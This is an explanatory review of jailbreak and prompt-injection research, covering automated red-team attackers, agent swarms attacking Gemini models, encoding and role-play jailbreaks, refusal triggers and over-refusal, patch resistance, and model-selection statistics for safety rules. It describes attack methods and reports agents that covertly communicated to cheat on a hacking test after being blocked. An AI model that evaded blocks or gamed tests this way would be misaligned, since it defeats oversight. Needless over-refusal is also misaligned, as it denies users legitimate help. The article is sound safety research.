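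An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attacks disguised as the model's own reasoning. In Wallace and colleagues' test, the success rate of these attacks fell from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 to 4.1% on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for months by then, so the test probably used new examples of a known strategy. The improvement is still large, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

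The model did much worse in the fourth row, which comes closest to testing an unseen family of attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs programs. The rates overstate what a typical attacker would achieve because they chose these attacks for their strength. Grading errors also made a perfect score impossible on some tests. Even so, the gap between 0.05% and rates of 11% or more shows how much the answer depends on which attacks a developer reports.

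The third row gives an average per attempt, so it understates how often an attacker who can try many times would succeed.

OpenAI says the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities unaffected. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its results on prompt injection may not carry over to those.

### Does resistance to one attacker extend to another?

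The attacks in these tests of GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, its predecessors, or fixed collections. The model resisted every recorded human attack, which is evidence that its protection extends beyond GPT-Red's style of attack. But people wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that human attacks from the same competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and copy one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows how often they succeeded within 150 attempts, for each model used to run the agents.

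| Model running the attack | Success on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Success on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69% | 13% |

A developer who had only the three weaker attackers would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was almost immune. But it failed in 13 scenarios when a copy of itself attacked it, and in 34 when the attackers had up to 320 attempts. The same increase in attempts raised the attackers' success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash from 69% to 94%.

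Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. Agents run by Gemini 4 Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when they started with no recorded strategies, and in 95% when they could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario doesn't measure this advantage.

These rates are probably higher than those for harmful attacks on a finished product. The target actions were mostly harmless, so a model's knowledge of security gave it little reason to refuse, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of their attacker that used the open model GLM-5.3 had up to 25 attempts at each of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. It succeeded in 6 scenarios, while an existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

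Kurakin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6, whose training against GPT-Red may have made it more robust than Gemini 4 Argon. Its perfect score on the recorded human attacks does not show that it is, because recent Gemini models also resist nearly all attacks from that competition. A better test would use a strong attacker that was not used in developing GPT-5.6 and can learn from its replies.

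## Why do some fixes stay narrow while others spread?

A patch tends to spread to new attacks if they trigger internal activity in the model similar to that of the failures it was trained on, or if the patch targets something every attack needs, such as the harmful answer. It tends to stay narrow if the model has learned to refuse only a particular format, wording or trick. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but each explains only some of the results.

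### Abilities that safety training does not cover

Developers use far more text, and far more varied text, to teach a language model general abilities than to teach it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that models can therefore follow some kinds of request that their safety training never covered. The paper called this mismatched generalisation.

In one example, Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and answered only 3% of 32 requests. The more capable GPT-4 answered 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. GPT-4's extra ability created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo barely had. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger will not solve the problem unless safety training expands along with the models' abilities.

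Wei and colleagues also found what looked like a narrow patch. Anthropic seemed to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed on it, although the best of them worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded on Claude. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came in one of these role-plays. The researchers could not see Anthropic's or OpenAI's training data, so their evidence for the cause was indirect.

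Some attacks work for another reason, which Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make these goals conflict. One such attack worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, but on none when Wei and colleagues reversed its instructions. Training on more examples of attacks may not remove this conflict, because developers want the model to keep following instructions.

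More recent evidence on encoded attacks is mixed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers attacking safeguards in real use, and 19 of them used ciphers. But in the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), encoding and similar disguises had the lowest success rate of any attack family, at 9.4%, compared with 17.2% for the highest. Developers may have defended against the familiar encodings since 2023 but left gaps that mainly experts can find.

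Mismatched generalisation fits the language-game experiment, in which training on some games did not protect a model in others. It fits less well with the patch by Obidov and colleagues, which was trained on 15 plain harmful requests and still made eight kinds of jailbreak less successful. Explaining that result requires knowing which inputs produce similar activity inside the model, since even requests that share almost no words can do so.

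### A change that jailbreaks do not trigger

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using a small model trained on an artificial language. Each instruction combined an operation with something to perform it on, and whether it was unsafe depended on the combination. Similarly, in English, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. The researchers taught the model to carry out the operations, then fine-tuned it to answer every unsafe combination with a single "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal.

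They then examined how fine-tuning had changed the weights. If W is a layer's original weights, ΔW is the change, and a is the internal activity entering the layer, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW) · a = W · a + ΔW · a

For safe inputs, the added term ΔW · a was close to zero, so the layer did nearly the same as before. For unsafe inputs, the term was larger and pushed the layer's output in a direction the original weights hardly used. Safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed separate clusters. Similar clusters appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models.

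Jain, Lubana and colleagues next attacked the fine-tuned model. To imitate mismatched generalisation, they gave some operations a second name that never appeared in the safety fine-tuning. The model understood both names but had learned to refuse only the original. Other attacks combined a safe task with an unsafe one. With one of the three fine-tuning methods, success rates ranged from 31.5% for the weakest type of jailbreak to 97.2% for the strongest. Stronger attacks produced internal activity more like that of safe inputs, and the strongest triggered ΔW hardly more than safe inputs did.

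The researchers analysed only successful attacks, so they did not show that failed attacks looked any different inside the model. They also found that multiplying the weight change, ΔW, by more than 1 made the weakest fine-tuning method more robust to jailbreaks without harming performance on safe inputs. This would have done nothing if jailbreaks had not triggered the change at all, so some attacks probably triggered it too weakly to cause a refusal.

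Even a very small weight change can have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on many unrelated topics. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter, an addition to the weights that responds to only one direction of internal activity. Experts surveyed before the first reports did not expect such broad effects.

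Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the more a model's internal activity on training prompts overlapped with its activity on test prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift the two. This fits the account by Jain, Lubana and colleagues, but it is only a correlation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the spread as contested.

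A repair can also seem to spread when it has not. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase a model's misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in the length of the training replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly. If a patch seems to spread surprisingly fast, developers should check for simple differences between the new training data and the old, such as reply length.

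### Do different attacks exploit different features?

If all jailbreaks worked by the same internal mechanism, one patch might stop them all. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a mechanism in 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's internal activity before it replied.

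When tested on the same attack methods they were trained on, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and more than 80% of the time on three of them. Guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers then repeated the training, each time leaving out one of the most successful methods and testing the probes on it. On four of the models, average accuracy on the left-out methods fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe.

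The exception was Ministral 8B, with average accuracy between 74% and 79%. Kirch and colleagues describe this model as having no safety fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that attacks differ mainly in how they get around learned refusals, so they look more alike in a model that has learned little refusal behaviour.

Jailbreaks may still share a mechanism in a form that the probes could not detect, as Kirch and colleagues acknowledge. A probe's accuracy also depends on the cutoff score used to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. If an unfamiliar attack raised or lowered all the scores together, a probe could rank the prompts correctly and still misclassify many of them.

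A probe that fails to recognise new attacks may still help repair a model. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to adjust the models' internal activity while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. The best type of probe cut average compliance from 21% to 5%, while ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same data cut it to 12%. They did not test the repair on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the result shows only that it carried over from jailbreaks to plain requests.

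This difference may help to explain why Safe Unlearning, which targets the harmful answer instead of the attack, worked against several unseen families.

### Refusing the wrong features

A model can also learn to refuse in response to harmless phrases that surrounded harmful ones in its training data. Xue and colleagues found this in an experiment with stripped-down requests, and they call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

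To measure how far the effect spreads, Xue and colleagues reworded the harmless remainders from their training data to be less and less like the originals. The fine-tuned Llama 3 model refused 71% of the originals, 64% of a version that could leave out one detail, and 45% of a version that could leave out several. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused produced internal activity closer to that of the triggers than the prompts it answered did. A model that refuses new attacks because they resemble its training examples can therefore refuse harmless requests for the same reason.

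Relying on the wrong cues can also make a model miss attacks. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason at length before answering and found that their refusals depended partly on the standard formatting around each prompt and partly on alarming words. When the researchers removed the formatting but kept the request, the models became less safe. The models also often refused harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

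Liu and colleagues also tracked these habits during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the models became more dependent on formatting. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests the models were shifting towards relying on alarming words. After about 100 steps the reward was near its maximum, so training put little further pressure on the models to judge what the user wanted. The researchers inferred these stages from several measurements that changed together, and did not directly observe which cue a model was using.

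The remedy adds harmless requests that contain the same alarming words, and trains the model to make the same decision with or without the formatting. It reduced over-refusal by more than 58% and the loss of safety from missing formatting by up to 72%.

Xue and colleagues found that attack success and refusals of ordinary prompts do not always fall together. Their remedy trains the model on harmless examples that closely resemble the triggers. When they used less similar examples, attack success fell from 8% to about 4%, but refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 21% to as much as 60%. Some of the protection had come from refusing prompts because of false cues, so removing a false cue can let through attacks that the model had been blocking by accident.

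Guard classifiers can develop a similar weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in some training data, replies worded like refusals were almost always harmless, so guards trained on that data could label a harmful reply as safe because it contained similar wording. *Refuse without Refusal* found that formulaic wording in the refusals used for training can also make the main model more sensitive to superficial cues in prompts.

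### Problems that may resist patching

Better training data can correct a model's reliance on a false cue, but some writers argue that certain problems will keep returning however many patches developers add. *Patch resistance*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives two main reasons. Both concern a future system that pursues its own goals, rather than a chatbot under attack.

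One reason is that a capable system may look for the nearest option that its developers have not blocked. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest score U, and its programmers dislike the result, X. They subtract a penalty P from X and from everything they think resembles it, so the system now chooses the action with the highest value of

U − P

When a penalty is added to the highest-scoring action, very similar actions probably still score well, so the system is likely to choose one that barely escapes the penalty. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers tell a system to make people happy, then forbid it to give them heroin. It gives them cocaine instead, then new drugs that are not on the banned list, and later pays people to administer heroin.

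A fix may also stay narrow because the desired behaviour is too complicated to specify by listing exceptions. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple to a person, who already has a detailed idea of what counts as bad. If a system lacks that knowledge, each exception covers only a small part of what the programmers meant.

The argument assumes that the system is searching for ways to achieve a goal, that it has too many options for anyone to check, and that its programmers cannot define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a programmer can check every square. Chess has too many positions to check, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program does not need an endless series of patches.

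Patches against jailbreaks often meet these conditions, except that the attacker does the searching. The attacker has a goal and can write endless variations of a request, while the model's developers cannot list every harmful answer. Using program code to protect secrets avoided the need for such a list.

A reader commenting on the article about unblocked strategies objects that its argument mostly counts against one kind of design, in which a system maximises a crude goal and developers then add penalties for the bad results. The reader suggests that few sensible developers would build such a system, and that they would instead look for a design that did not need an explicit definition of the goal.

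Another reply is that a system could learn from its patches. In the example from *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. The robot could work out what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. The post leaves open whether this would work for less obvious rules, or whether the system would learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

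A comment on the same post describes a real case in which Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found an unexpectedly strong tactic in a naval war game. The organisers changed the rules to weaken it, but according to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole was to sink a damaged ship so that it would not slow down the rest of the fleet.

### Safety through many small repairs

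The economics blogger Nicholas Decker takes the opposite view in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026). He compares AI safety to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue causes an engine to fail, regulators require inspections for it. Engineers also test aircraft before accidents happen, build in backup systems and watch for warning signs. Decker expects AI developers to make progress in the same way, and doubts that anyone can solve the problems of a technology before it exists.

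*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* uses aviation to argue that society cannot rely on existing systems alone to make AI safe, because technical safety work and human institutions both take time to adapt while AI changes quickly.

The blog Astral Codex Ten disputes the comparison because an AI system, unlike a cracked engine part, may look for a way around a restriction. Its example comes from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on an incident at OpenAI in 2026. In June, some agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and blocked it, but did not work out what was happening. In July, agents found a better way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them used it to look for ways to cheat on the test.

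The July workaround is close to what the idea of an unblocked strategy predicts. However, OpenAI had blocked a symptom without finding the cause, which aviation investigators would also consider a poor repair. The test contained problems that were impossible to solve honestly. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that AI companies may be able to remove such problems from their tests in future, which would be the kind of repair Decker has in mind.

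### What happens after several patches?

These views make different predictions about a series of patches.

| View | After each patch | When AI systems become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems resist patching | The next failure resembles the last and is about as easy to find | Old patches are likely to fail badly |
| Small repairs add up | Old failures stay fixed and new ones become rarer | New faults appear, but the same methods can fix them |
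| Systems can learn from patches | Some failures disappear before anyone reports them | The result depends on whether the system learned the intended rule |

Sangfor's record mostly supports the view in the second row. The company could keep adding patches without losing much of the earlier protection. But earlier patches did little to improve the classifier's score on the next threat, so there was little sign that it had learned a general rule. This was also a fairly easy test of that view, because the threats covered different topics and techniques, and nobody was deliberately reworking each attack as soon as Sangfor blocked it.

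When attackers adapt, the evidence partly supports both the first and second rows. GPT-Red kept finding new strategies after the defending models could block its old ones. But repeated repairs can make new attacks harder to find. Anthropic's paid attackers found serious jailbreaks less often in its later safeguards, although changes in the test make that comparison uncertain.

Some defences have weakened as models have become more capable, which is the pattern predicted in the first row. GPT-4, for example, can read encoded requests. A stronger attacker can have a similar effect even if the patched model stays the same. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three weaker models but sometimes failed against a copy of itself.

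A fairer test of the first two views would keep the attacker's ability and budget the same and count how many attempts the attacker needs to find a new successful attack after each patch. That number should rise with each patch if small repairs add up, but stay about the same if the problem resists patching, even though the patches block every attack the developers have already seen.

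## When does a special-case exception earn its place, according to model-selection theory?

A special-case exception is worth adding if it improves predictions about new cases as well as the cases that prompted it. Statisticians can estimate this from the original data by scoring how well a model fits and subtracting a penalty for each adjustable number in it. The standard penalties work reasonably well for an exception that someone had reason to consider in advance, but they are too small for one found by searching the data.

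### Ad hoc repairs

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar kind of patch, an assumption added to a theory to explain away an observation that contradicts it. Critics call such patches ad hoc, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes several attempts to explain what is wrong with them. Karl Popper objected to patches that nobody could test independently of the problem they were meant to solve. Imre Lakatos let scientists protect a theory's core by adjusting the assumptions around it, provided that each new version predicted something unexpected.

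The motive for a repair is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. Some philosophers have classed this as an ad hoc rescue, but physicists detected the particle in 1956.

In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed replacing the question of whether a repair to a theory is ad hoc with a quantitative one, whether the repaired theory should predict new data better than the original did. An added assumption usually makes a theory more flexible, and a more flexible theory can fit random noise along with the real pattern. Forster and Sober argued that a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike shows how to correct for this.

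Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, define a model's predictive accuracy as how well, on average, it fits a second set of data after being fitted to a first set from the same source. The average covers all the data sets that the source might produce.

### Why a fitted model looks better than it is

Statisticians usually measure fit by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data. They work with its natural logarithm, ln L, which is closer to zero when the fit is better. They fit a model by choosing the values of its adjustable numbers, or parameters, that make ln L as high as possible.

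Norton uses coin tosses in *Simplicity in Model Selection* (2021) to show why this maximum is misleading. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100. A model with one parameter, the chance of heads, fits these tosses best at 55%, where ln L is −68.8. The true chance of 50% gives −69.3, so the wrong value looks better by 0.5. Another 100 tosses will contain 50 heads on average, and on those the fitted value scores −69.8, which is 0.5 worse than the true value's −69.3. The fitted value's score on the original tosses is therefore 1 higher than its average score on new ones.

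The same thing happens on average for any coin, if the number of tosses is large. Let p be a possible chance of heads, p̂ the best-fitting value and p* the true one. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola:

ln L(p) ≈ ln L(p̂) − (p − p̂)² / (2s²)

Here s² is the average squared distance between p̂ and p*, which equals p*(1 − p*)/N for N tosses. On the original data, the true value p* therefore scores ½ lower on average than the fitted value p̂.

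New data have their own best-fitting value, which differs from p* by a similar amount, independently of the first, so the squared distance between the two fitted values averages 2s². On the new data, the old fitted value therefore scores 1 below the peak on average, while the true value scores ½ below it. The old fitted value thus averages ½ better than the true value on the data it was fitted to and ½ worse on new data, so the fit to the old data overstates the fit to new data by an average of 1.

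Each further parameter adds another 1, so a model with k parameters has an expected score of about ln L − k on new data. Akaike multiplied this by −2 to give the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

A lower AIC is better, so an exception that adds one parameter must raise 2 ln L by more than 2 to be worth including. On average, a useless parameter raises 2 ln L by 1 on the original data and lowers it by 1 on new data, so the change on the original data overstates the change on new data by 2.

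AIC's correction is right on average but can mislead in a particular case. In Norton's example, AIC favours the fair-coin model over the fitted one when 100 tosses give between 43 and 57 heads. A fair coin gives a result outside that range about 13% of the time, and AIC then favours the fitted model even though its extra parameter is unnecessary.

### A stricter penalty

In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978), Gideon Schwarz looked for the model that is most probable given the data, rather than the one expected to predict best. This involves averaging a model's likelihood over all the parameter values it allows, weighted by how plausible each value was before seeing the data.

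A flexible model does worse on this average because most of its possible parameter values fit badly. With n observations, only values within a distance of roughly 1/√n of the best one fit well. Each parameter therefore shrinks the average likelihood by a factor of about √n, which lowers its logarithm by ½ ln n. Multiplying by −2 again gives the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

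BIC's penalty per parameter is larger than AIC's once there are at least eight observations, and it grows with the number of observations. When that number is large, the weights given to different parameter values beforehand hardly matter. *Generalizing the Derivation of the Schwarz Information Criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 1999) explains that BIC is still an approximation. It can be a poor one for small samples.

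### One phrase and 200 prompts

Suppose a developer records whether each of 200 attempts to jailbreak a chat model succeeded. The developer then fits a formula with five parameters that predicts each prompt's chance of success from features such as its length and language. The formula's ln L is −60, which means it typically gave a probability of about 74% to the actual outcome.

The developer then adds an exception that raises the predicted chance of success for any prompt containing a certain phrase, with a sixth parameter setting the size of the increase. This brings ln L up to −57.5 and the typical probability to 75%.

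| | Five-parameter formula | With the phrase rule |
|---|---|---|
| ln L | −60 | −57.5 |
| AIC | 10 + 120 = 130 | 12 + 115 = 127 |
| BIC | 26.5 + 120 = 146.5 | 31.8 + 115 = 146.8 |

The rule raises 2 ln L (twice the log-likelihood) by 5. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 2, so AIC falls and a developer using it keeps the rule. BIC's penalty is ln 200, or about 5.3, so BIC rises slightly and a developer using it drops the rule.

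AIC and BIC disagree here largely because BIC is meant to find the more probable formula, and AIC the one that should predict better. BIC also favours the simpler formula only slightly. If the two formulas were equally probable to begin with, a difference of 0.3 makes the simpler one about 54% probable. A developer might reasonably follow AIC here if adding a useless rule would do little harm, but might not if it would block many harmless prompts.

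More data would probably settle whether the phrase affects success. If it does, the gain in 2 ln L should grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts, so 2,000 prompts might give a gain of 40 or 50. AIC's penalty would still be 2, and BIC's would have risen only to 7.6. If the phrase has no effect, the gain will average about 1 however many prompts the developer collects.

However, the new prompts have to be independent. If the developer logged every prompt twice, the gain would double to 10 and both criteria would favour the rule, even though the copies contain no new information. Near-copies in jailbreak collections can inflate a gain in the same way.

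### The best of 50 phrases

The example so far assumes that the developer considered only one phrase. Suppose instead that the developer tried 50 phrases and kept the one that raised ln L the most.

A useless phrase nearly always improves the fit a little, because its parameter can adjust to noise. Under the standard large-sample approximation, the gain in 2 ln L from a useless phrase chosen in advance averages 1 and reaches 5 only about 2.5% of the time. But the best of 50 independent useless phrases typically gains about 6, more than the 5 that the developer saw.

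| Gain in 2 ln L | Chance that one useless phrase exceeds it | Chance that the best of 50 does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (AIC's penalty) | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 5 (the gain in the example) | 2.5% | 72% |
| 5.3 (BIC's penalty for 200 prompts) | 2% | 66% |

Such a search would almost certainly turn up a useless phrase that passes AIC, and probably one that passes BIC. On 200 new prompts, the best useless phrase would typically lose about as much as it gained on the old ones. A gain of 6 points therefore overstates its future performance by about 12 points, while AIC subtracts only 2.

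These figures would be lower if many of the phrases often appeared in the same prompts, since the developer would then have fewer than 50 separate chances to be lucky. They are also unreliable for a phrase that appears in only two or three prompts. They show that a gain of 5 after such a search is weak evidence for the chosen phrase, but the phrase may still be useful.

Fatollahi and Alishahi explain why any search for the lowest AIC has this effect. AIC may be right on average for each model separately, but the lowest score is likely to be low partly because of chance features of the data. The more models someone compares, the larger the role of chance tends to be. They therefore warn against adding candidates freely in the belief that AIC will reject the bad ones.

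### Two ways to account for the search

Cross-validation tests each model on data not used to fit it, so it needs no penalty formula. The reason for such a test, as Pollock writes in *The AIC Criterion*, is that a model should be judged by how well it explains samples other than its own. The developer could split the 200 prompts into ten groups of 20 and leave each group out in turn, as leave-one-family-out testing does with attack families.

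Cross-validation accounts for the search only if the developer repeats the search in every round, trying all 50 phrases on the nine training groups and scoring the winner on the tenth. If the developer instead picks the best phrase using all 200 prompts and only then divides them into groups, the choice already depends on the prompts in the test group. When the search is repeated, the winning phrase may differ from round to round, which would suggest that the search is picking up noise.

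The minimum description length principle handles the search differently, by treating a model as a way to compress data. Suppose the developer wants to tell a colleague, who already has the 200 prompts, which of them succeeded. Listing the outcomes one by one takes 200 bits. A formula that predicts the outcomes can shorten this list, because likely outcomes can have short codes, but the message must then also describe the formula.

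Encoding the outcomes with the five-parameter formula takes about 86.6 bits. Each parameter adds about ½ log₂ 200, or 3.8 bits, so the total is 105.7 bits. Adding the phrase rule cuts the outcomes to 83.0 bits, but with six parameters the total is 105.9 bits. BIC gave the same near-tie in different units.

If the phrase came from a list of 50, the message must also identify which one it was, which takes another log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. The total rises to 111.5 bits, and the rule is no longer close to being worth including. A developer who found the phrase by reading through the log, rather than from a list, could have noticed any of thousands of phrases, and identifying one phrase out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits.

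In a 2007 reply, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy disputed Forster and Sober's choice of AIC. They defended minimum message length, a Bayesian relative of description length, as a better definition of simplicity, and argued that it works well on many statistical problems where AIC does badly. In the phrase example, description length has the advantage that the developer can see how much the search adds to the total length, but only if the developer is honest about how many phrases were considered.

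### Freezing the parameters

A developer can also avoid the penalty without searching through a list. Suppose the developer fits all six parameters to the 200 prompts, then presents the result as a formula with no adjustable parameters. Its predictions and its ln L of −57.5 are unchanged, but k is now 0, so AIC and BIC both fall to 115. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem, because the fixed formula is one member of the family the developer started with.

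Pattern rules can also look less flexible than they are. A rule that blocks a fixed string of characters has no numbers to adjust, so a penalty based on parameter count would be zero. But in Peng and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote and revised such rules until they caught the known attacks, and choosing the characters gave it room to fit those attacks.

Forster and Sober answer with the example of a kitchen scale. Someone weighs an object at 7 kg, then tosses a coin and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The method is right on average because the additions and subtractions cancel out, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. AIC is also right on average for a fixed formula, but it is too favourable to this one because the developer chose that formula to match these data.

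Fatollahi and Alishahi agree with the conclusion but think the argument may be too broad. Taken literally, it would count against any very simple model that fits very well, even one that somebody proposed before seeing the data. They suggest considering the whole procedure of fitting and freezing a formula instead. With a different 200 prompts, the developer would have frozen a different formula. Over many repetitions, the frozen formula's log-likelihood is too high by 1 per parameter on average, which is the overstatement AIC was meant to remove.

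They checked this with ten million simulated data sets of 100 points each. When they froze each data set's best cubic curve, which has four parameters, the resulting error averaged 3.9991 units of log-likelihood. They then fixed one curve in advance and looked only at the data sets whose best cubic fell close to it. There, the fixed curve led the adjustable cubic model by 3.2 units on average, and only 0.4 of that was error.

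A good fit is therefore much better evidence for a formula that someone proposed beforehand. But Fatollahi and Alishahi chose their fixed curve to be close to the truth. A curve proposed for a bad reason would rarely fit the data so well, and when it did, luck would account for more of its lead.

From this they derive a rule that covers both freezing and searching. AIC and BIC are reliable only if the reason for considering each candidate comes from outside the current data. In the phrase example, if another company had reported the phrase in its own jailbreak logs, the developer would have good grounds to test that phrase alone, and AIC's penalty of 2 would be about right. If the developer noticed the phrase while reading the 200 prompts, the same penalty would be too small.

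Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, wrote that no formal rule could determine when someone may fix a parameter at a particular value. Fatollahi and Alishahi offer their rule as one that can. But it can be hard to apply, because a developer who has already read the log may find it hard to judge whether a reason is really independent of it, and an outsider will find it harder.

### Prediction and accommodation

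These arguments imply that a rule's history affects how far one should trust it. Philosophers have disputed this since at least the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction imaginary. He suggested that it seems real because a hypothesis proposed before seeing the evidence usually has some other reason behind it, while one made to fit the evidence may have none. Fatollahi and Alishahi reached a similar rule a century later.

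The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that makes Whewell's side more persuasive. One person watches 99 coin tosses, lists the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The two lists fit the evidence equally well, but most people would put more trust in the second person's final prediction, because 99 correct guesses suggest some reliable method.

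Hitchcock and Sober (2004) take a position between the two sides in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation (fitting a theory to evidence one already has) is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting. In one example, Marsha measures her desk at 150 cm and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 cm wide. She fitted her hypothesis to the data, but nobody would ask her to predict the width first. Estimating only one number leaves little room for overfitting.

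Hitchcock and Sober argue that a successful prediction is valuable as a sign that the scientist has not overfitted. Douglas and Magnus point out that, on their argument, the prediction has no further value for someone who already knows that the scientist balanced fit against complexity properly.

Outsiders seldom know how many rules a developer tried before choosing a safety patch. Someone who sees only the phrase rule and its gain of 5 cannot tell whether it was the developer's first idea or the best of 50. A test on later prompts works without that information, because a gain that came from trying many rules should disappear. Such a test is therefore most useful to people who did not see the developer build the patch.

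Successful prediction is also easy to fake. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence. A developer would do much the same by reporting a patch's success on "unseen" attacks after using those attacks to choose between versions of the patch.

Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage because data that came before a theory are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. In the phrase example, the 200 logged prompts existed before the developer had a rule to defend. A developer who has already announced a rule has some incentive to test it on easy prompts, which is a reason to let outsiders choose the test prompts. But the advantage Dellsén describes does not correct for the developer having searched the original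 prompts for a rule that fits them.

### Is simplicity doing any work?

Norton thinks Forster and Sober drew too broad a lesson from Akaike's theorem. They applied it to debates such as the one between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, where random noise is not the main issue. Norton argues that the theorem shows nothing about simplicity in general, and that simplicity only stands in for facts about the case at hand.

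The derivation supports this. In Norton's version, it assumes that the true description is among those the model allows and that there is plenty of data. Under those conditions, each parameter adds the same average error, which is why the number of parameters appears in the formula. The derivation doesn't assume that the world is simple or that simple theories are more likely to be true. People interpret the parameter count as a penalty for complexity only afterwards. Where the conditions fail, as they do for neural networks, the penalty may be wrong.

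Norton also uses a version of the sub-family problem. If someone fixes one parameter of a two-parameter model at its best-fitting value, the resulting one-parameter model will score better on AIC. A person can recognise this as a trick only by knowing where the value came from, and AIC's formula doesn't include that information.

In another of Norton's examples, a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. Most people would conclude that it comes at about noon, rather than that it repeats those three times in a cycle, even though the cycle fits perfectly. The first conclusion is simpler, but our reason to prefer it is what we know about buses and traffic. If the company ran a three-day timetable, the cycle would be the better guess.

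Forster and Sober could accept much of this, since they too rely on a theorem that holds only under certain conditions. The disagreement is mainly about how far the theorem's lesson extends beyond noisy data. Norton's point matters in practice for safety patches, because one of the background facts is that the next data will come from the same source as the last. AIC and cross-validation on the logged prompts estimate how well the phrase rule would do on more prompts like those. This corresponds to the second row in the five levels of test, fresh prompts that use the same strategy. Neither method estimates how well the rule would do on an unseen variant or an unseen family.

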